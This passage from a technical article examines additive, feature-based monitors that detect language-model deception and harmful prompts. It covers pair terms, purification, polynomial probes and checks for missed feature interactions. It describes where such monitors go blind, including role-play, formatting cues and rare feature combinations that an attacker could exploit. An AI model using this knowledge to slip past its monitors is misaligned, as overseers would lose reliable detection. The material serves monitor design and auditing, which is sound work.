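The probability-scale version is off by 20 points in every cell, and one of its predictions falls outside the range of 0 to 100%. The log-odds version is off by about 9 points in every cell. Yet with a threshold of 50%, both versions make the best possible decision in all four cells. Both also achieve the best possible AUC, 0.857, so an ordinary test would not reveal these errors.

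The readout is still misleading. Role-play contributes −2.9 on the log-odds scale, which divides the predicted odds of deception by about 19 for every statement. It looks like general evidence of honesty, but it does not change how often true statements are deceptive. An auditor could reasonably object that acting does not make a model honest, and suspect a spurious cue. A controlled test on true statements would seem to confirm this, because adding role-play lowers the score from 19% to 1% while the actual rate stays at 10%.

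If the auditor then deletes the role-play term, the score of a false statement in role-play rises from 19% to 81%. The monitor starts flagging actors' lines, as two real deception probes did when a model recited a line from a play. The controlled test was misleading because it changed the setting only for a true statement. Changing it for false statements too would have shown that the monitor needs the role-play term.

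### Two flat curves

Other interactions leave no trace in the curves. Suppose one feature is active when the model knows the answer to a question, and another when it says that it knows. The model deceives if it hides knowledge or bluffs, so deception is likely when the two features disagree:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | 10% | 90% |
| Doesn't know | 90% | 10% |

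This pattern is an exclusive-or. If the four cells are equally common, the average is 50% in every row and column, so both curves are flat. The additive model then predicts 50% for everything, and its AUC is 0.5. A model that can use the combination of the two features reaches an AUC of 0.9.

The two features would probably not get into the model, because the selection step in RAGLens ranks features one at a time. Each carries zero bits of information about the label by itself, although together they carry 0.53 bits.

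In practice the cells are rarely this balanced, and the curve depends on how often the model knows the answer. If it knows the answer to 80% of the questions, a denial of knowledge is deceptive 74% of the time and a claim of knowledge 26% of the time, so claiming knowledge looks honest. If it knows only 20% of the answers, these figures swap and the curve slopes the other way. An interaction could therefore reverse a monitor's score between datasets. Such a reversal happened on Liars' Bench, but Moustafa and colleagues found that adding products of activations helped little there.

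### Pair terms and the search for them

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed adding functions of two features to the additive model:

g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

The right-hand sum covers a few chosen pairs. Each pair term f_jk gives an amount for every combination of the two features' values. In the role-play example, the pair term's heat map has one feature on each axis and four cells. On the probability scale, adding 20 points to the top and bottom rows of the table and subtracting 20 from the middle two makes every prediction exact.

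The difficulty is choosing which pairs to plot. D features form D(D − 1)/2 pairs. RAGLens keeps about 1,024 features, and 1,024 features form 523,776 pairs, far too many for anyone to read as heat maps. The SAE behind one version of RAGLens has 131,072 features, which form about 8.6 billion pairs.

The usual search method, FAST, avoids fitting every pair. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, FAST fits the single-feature curves first and then adds pairs one by one, each time choosing the pair that most reduces the remaining error. This would find the role-play interaction easily, since the remaining errors follow the combination exactly. It would also find the exclusive-or if both features were still available. However, many searches test a pair only if both features already have an effect of their own, so they would never test two features with flat curves. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019)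 discuss this restriction in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*.

A neural network can instead learn which pairs to use during training. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) found that neural additive models with a term for every pair ran out of memory at little more than 100 features (*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*). Their version fixes the number of curves and heat maps in advance. Each input to a term starts as a weighted mixture of all the features, and training sharpens the weights until only one feature is left. This let them use pair terms on datasets with 500 to 5,000 features, which is the right range for a detector like RAGLens.

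Even a short list of heat maps can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that standard software produces contours so irregular that nobody can check them against what they know about the subject. Koike instead restricts each pair term to one smooth hill or valley and uses only 15 pair terms. On bicycle hire data, this model had a typical error of 66 bicycles, compared with 100 for an explainable boosting machine without pair terms and 49 for one with them. The simple shapes therefore achieved about two thirds of the boosting machine's improvement from pair terms, and gave a reader far less to inspect.

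### The same model with different curves

Pair terms also make the single-feature curves ambiguous. The table, in percentage points, shows three ways to write an exact model of the role-play example. All three give identical predictions.

| Version | Constant | False statement | Role-play | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | +80 for false statements outside role-play |
| B | 10 | +80 | 0 | −80 for false statements in role-play |
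| C | 30 | +20 if false, −20 if true | −20 in role-play, +20 outside | +20 or −20 in each cell |

A reader would think from version A that neither feature matters by itself, from version B that only false statements do, and from version C that role-play is a sign of honesty. Lengerich and colleagues make the same point with logical operations. A heat map that looks like "and" and one that looks like "or" can belong to the same model, because both are an exclusive-or plus adjustments to the single-feature curves.

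The choice of version also changes the result of an edit. Suppose an auditor removes role-play from the model by deleting its curve and the pair term. A false statement then scores 10% in version A, 90% in version B and 50% in version C, although all three versions gave the same scores before the edit.

Lengerich and colleagues propose a rule for picking one version, which they call purification. It keeps in the pair term only what the curves cannot express. The procedure is short:

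1. Take the average of each row of the heat map, subtract it from the row and add it to the curve of the feature on that axis.
2. Do the same for each column and the other feature.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Move the average of each curve into the constant.

To get from version A to version C, we first move the row averages into the curve for false statements, which adds 40 points, and then move the column averages into the curve for role-play, which adds ±20. This procedure never changes a prediction. The resulting form is called the functional ANOVA decomposition, and it is unique as long as the data cover the combinations of features. Deleting role-play from version C leaves false statements at 50%, the average of 90% and 10%, which is the right answer for a monitor that doesn't know the setting.

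The averages depend on how common each combination is. If only one statement in ten is false, deception averages 18% outside role-play and 10% within it. The purified effect of role-play then shrinks from 40 points to 8, even though the monitor's behavior hasn't changed. An auditor should ask which data the averages come from, and may want to repeat the purification with the mix of statements and contexts expected in use.

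Lengerich and colleagues found that this matters on real data. In a model of Californian house prices, the heat map for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, because of the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. Purification corrected this. In a model of intensive-care deaths, purification barely changed the curve for age but substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which took part in many pair terms. That model's curves were fitted before its pair terms, so purification can still be needed when terms are fitted in this order.

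### Polynomial probes

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, added interactions to a monitor for harmful prompts. Their truncated polynomial classifier begins with an ordinary linear probe on the average activations z of a prompt, and adds products of activations:

score = w0 + Σ w_i · z_i + Σ w_ij · z_i · z_j + …

The full version continues to products of five activations. At the layer they used in Gemma 3 27B, z has 5,376 entries, so the pairwise part alone would need about 29 million weights. The researchers cut this to about 344,000 by building the weights from 64 directions u_r:

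Σ w_ij · z_i · z_j = Σ λ_r · (u_r · z)²

Each direction works like a small probe whose output is squared and then multiplied by λ_r. Training fits the linear probe first, freezes it, adds the pairwise part, freezes that, and so on. A developer can therefore stop after any stage and still have a working monitor. The system can also compute the higher terms only for prompts where the score is uncertain.

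The researchers trained on WildGuardMix, a large collection that includes many prompts written to evade safeguards. The table shows the F1 score on its test prompts.

| Language model | Linear probe | Polynomial, up to fifth order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.5 |

The gain averages less than one point but varies by category. On Gemma, accuracy rose by almost 10 points for prompts about individuals' private information and for prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination. The test set has only about 1,700 prompts, so the figures for single categories are noisy.

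The polynomial's advantage over the linear probe also grew on data from another source. On the same layer of Gemma, it improved the F1 score by only 1.6 points on WildGuardMix, but by 11.4 points on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot (from 46.3 to 57.7). On ToxicChat, the polynomial raised false alarms on fewer harmless messages (8.0% against 12.5%) and caught more of the toxic ones (82.2% against 78.7%). Moving the linear probe's threshold could not achieve both improvements.

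These gains do not prove that named features interact, because the term (u_r · z)² depends on a single direction. If an SAE has a feature that points the same way, an additive model could reproduce the term without an interaction term by giving that feature a U-shaped curve. Some of what a linear probe misses may therefore be curvature in the effect of a single feature, which RAGLens-style curves can already express.

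The polynomial is readable only in the sense that a program can calculate exactly how much each pair of activations added to the score for any prompt. When a prompt asked how to build a nuclear bomb, the score up to the pairwise stage was 18.11, and the strongest pairs of different activations added about 0.005 each. There are some 14 million such pairs, and none of the activations has a name. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations are dense and hard for people to understand. They suggest trying the same polynomials on SAE features, or limiting the products to a few important activations.

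### Measuring and limiting interactions

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) offers a way to measure and control how far a model departs from additivity. Its model gives each feature several curves instead of one, and a gate mixes them based on the values of all the features. A feature's contribution always lies between its lowest and highest curves, so a plot can show this range as a band. For role-play in version B, the band would run from −80 points to 0, counting the pair term as part of role-play's contribution. From the band's width, an auditor could tell that the effect depends on something else, but not what it depends on.

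Their measure of additivity is the average, over all features, of

(variation in the feature's contribution that its own value explains) / (all variation in its contribution).

A purely additive model scores 1. In the example, role-play contributes −80 points for false statements and nothing for true ones, so its own value explains only a third of the variation in its contribution. During training, a penalty λ pulls each feature's curves together. The table shows how this penalty affects the error in predicting Californian house prices (lower is better).

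| Penalty λ | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

Making the model fully additive raised the error by 29%, but a moderate penalty raised it hardly at all. A team could train a monitor with several penalties and measure how much additivity increases the error before relying on single-feature curves. The method has not yet been tested on internal features, and the real datasets in the paper had at most 90 features.

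Guarantees about individual decisions also become harder to compute once features interact. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of features that settles a decision, whatever values the other features take within a permitted range. In an audit, finding such a set could prove that a harmful prompt can pass because of its style. In the formatting example from the first section, an active formatting feature alone guarantees that a prompt passes, because the sum is −1.5 even with a harmful topic.

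In an additive model, one can find the worst case for each remaining feature separately and add up the results. This fails when two pair terms share a feature, because the value that is worst for one term may be harmless for the other. Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set can be as hard as it is for a general neural network, even when each term involves only a small, fixed number of features, and that the running time may grow exponentially.

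They recover practical methods in two situations. If the interacting features fall into small separate groups, they can treat each group as a unit and still find the true minimum number of features. Otherwise, they assume the worst case for each term separately, which gives a valid guarantee but may include more features than necessary. On HELOC, a credit dataset, the method for small groups needed 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for two simpler searches. It took about 12 minutes per decision, so it suits an audit of selected cases better than live monitoring.

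*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that some of these questions stay hard even for purely additive models if the curves are neural networks or tree ensembles over continuous inputs, because finding the highest and lowest points of such a curve is hard. The problem disappears when each feature has few possible values. Each curve in RAGLens has at most 32 levels, so a program can check them all.

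### How additive are monitors?

Some evidence suggests that monitors lose little by ignoring interactions. Black-box predictors did no better than the additive model on the features that RAGLens uses, and polynomials improved harmful-prompt detection by about a point. This is plausible for a classifier that reads a middle layer. The language model has already combined many words and concepts by that layer, so a single feature may represent "lying outside of a game".

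In other fields, how much pair terms help depends on the data. In Koike's tests, they raised the AUC of explainable boosting machines by only 0.002 for diabetes and 0.001 for income, but halved the error for bicycle hire. We therefore can't assume that they would add as little for deception as they did for diabetes.

A more serious weakness is that all these comparisons average over the available data. If the training and test sets in the role-play example contain no false statements made in role-play, an additive model can fit the other three cells exactly, with a base rate of 10%, a large effect for false statements and no effect for role-play. It then matches the best black-box model on every test from that source, but it predicts 90% for a false statement made in role-play, when the right answer is 10%.

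Adding a pair term would not help, because one combination of the two features is missing from the data. A black-box model lacks the same examples, so its failure to outperform the additive model is not evidence that the features' effects are additive.

If the combination of features is rare instead of missing, the interaction can be learned, but it barely affects the results. In simulations by Xiong and colleagues where one feature reversed part of another's effect in only 1% of examples, an ordinary additive model fit the majority and missed the reversal, while versions with more curves per feature recovered it. Those simulations had two informative features and little noise, so finding such a pattern among a thousand internal features would be much harder. An attacker can also make a rare combination common by using it on purpose.

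### Checks for a missed interaction

Subject knowledge is the best guide to which pairs to check. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) recommends adding a few pair terms when subject knowledge or the pattern of errors suggests them. For a monitor, the likely pairs combine content with context: a false statement with role-play, a dangerous topic with a fictional setting, or a denial with what the model knows. A team can list these pairs before training and count the examples of each combination. It will need new data for any combination that has none.

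The next check compares the actual rate of misbehaviour in each cell with the average score there. In the role-play example, the log-odds model predicts a rate of 19% for false statements in role-play, but the actual rate is 10%. That gap is about two standard errors with 50 examples in the cell, and about four with 200. Errors that are positive in two opposite corners of the table and negative in the other two indicate an interaction. The check also detects the exclusive-or, even though both of its curves are flat, but only if the table includes both features.

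A team can also train a flexible classifier on the same features and compare it with the additive monitor within each category of harm and on data from other sources. The ToxicChat result shows why the overall score is not enough. If the flexible classifier wins somewhere, the team can write four versions of each prompt in that area, with and without each of two properties, and calculate

S(both) − S(first only) − S(second only) + S(neither),

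where S is the flexible classifier's score. If the properties do not interact, the result is zero. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) advises repeating this kind of test against many different backgrounds, because an interaction may appear only in some of them.

The scores must be on the log-odds scale. In the formatting example, the four scores as probabilities give 18 − 73 − 1 + 12 = −44 percentage points, which looks like a strong interaction. On the log-odds scale, they give −1.5 − 1 + 4.5 − 2 = 0, as they must for an additive monitor. Lengerich and colleagues describe a simple version of the same effect, in which the product of two numbers is an interaction but its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

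Anyone who adds a pair term for an interaction should purify the model before reading it again. If they then edit a suspicious feature, they should edit its curve and all its pair terms together and retest in every cell of the table.
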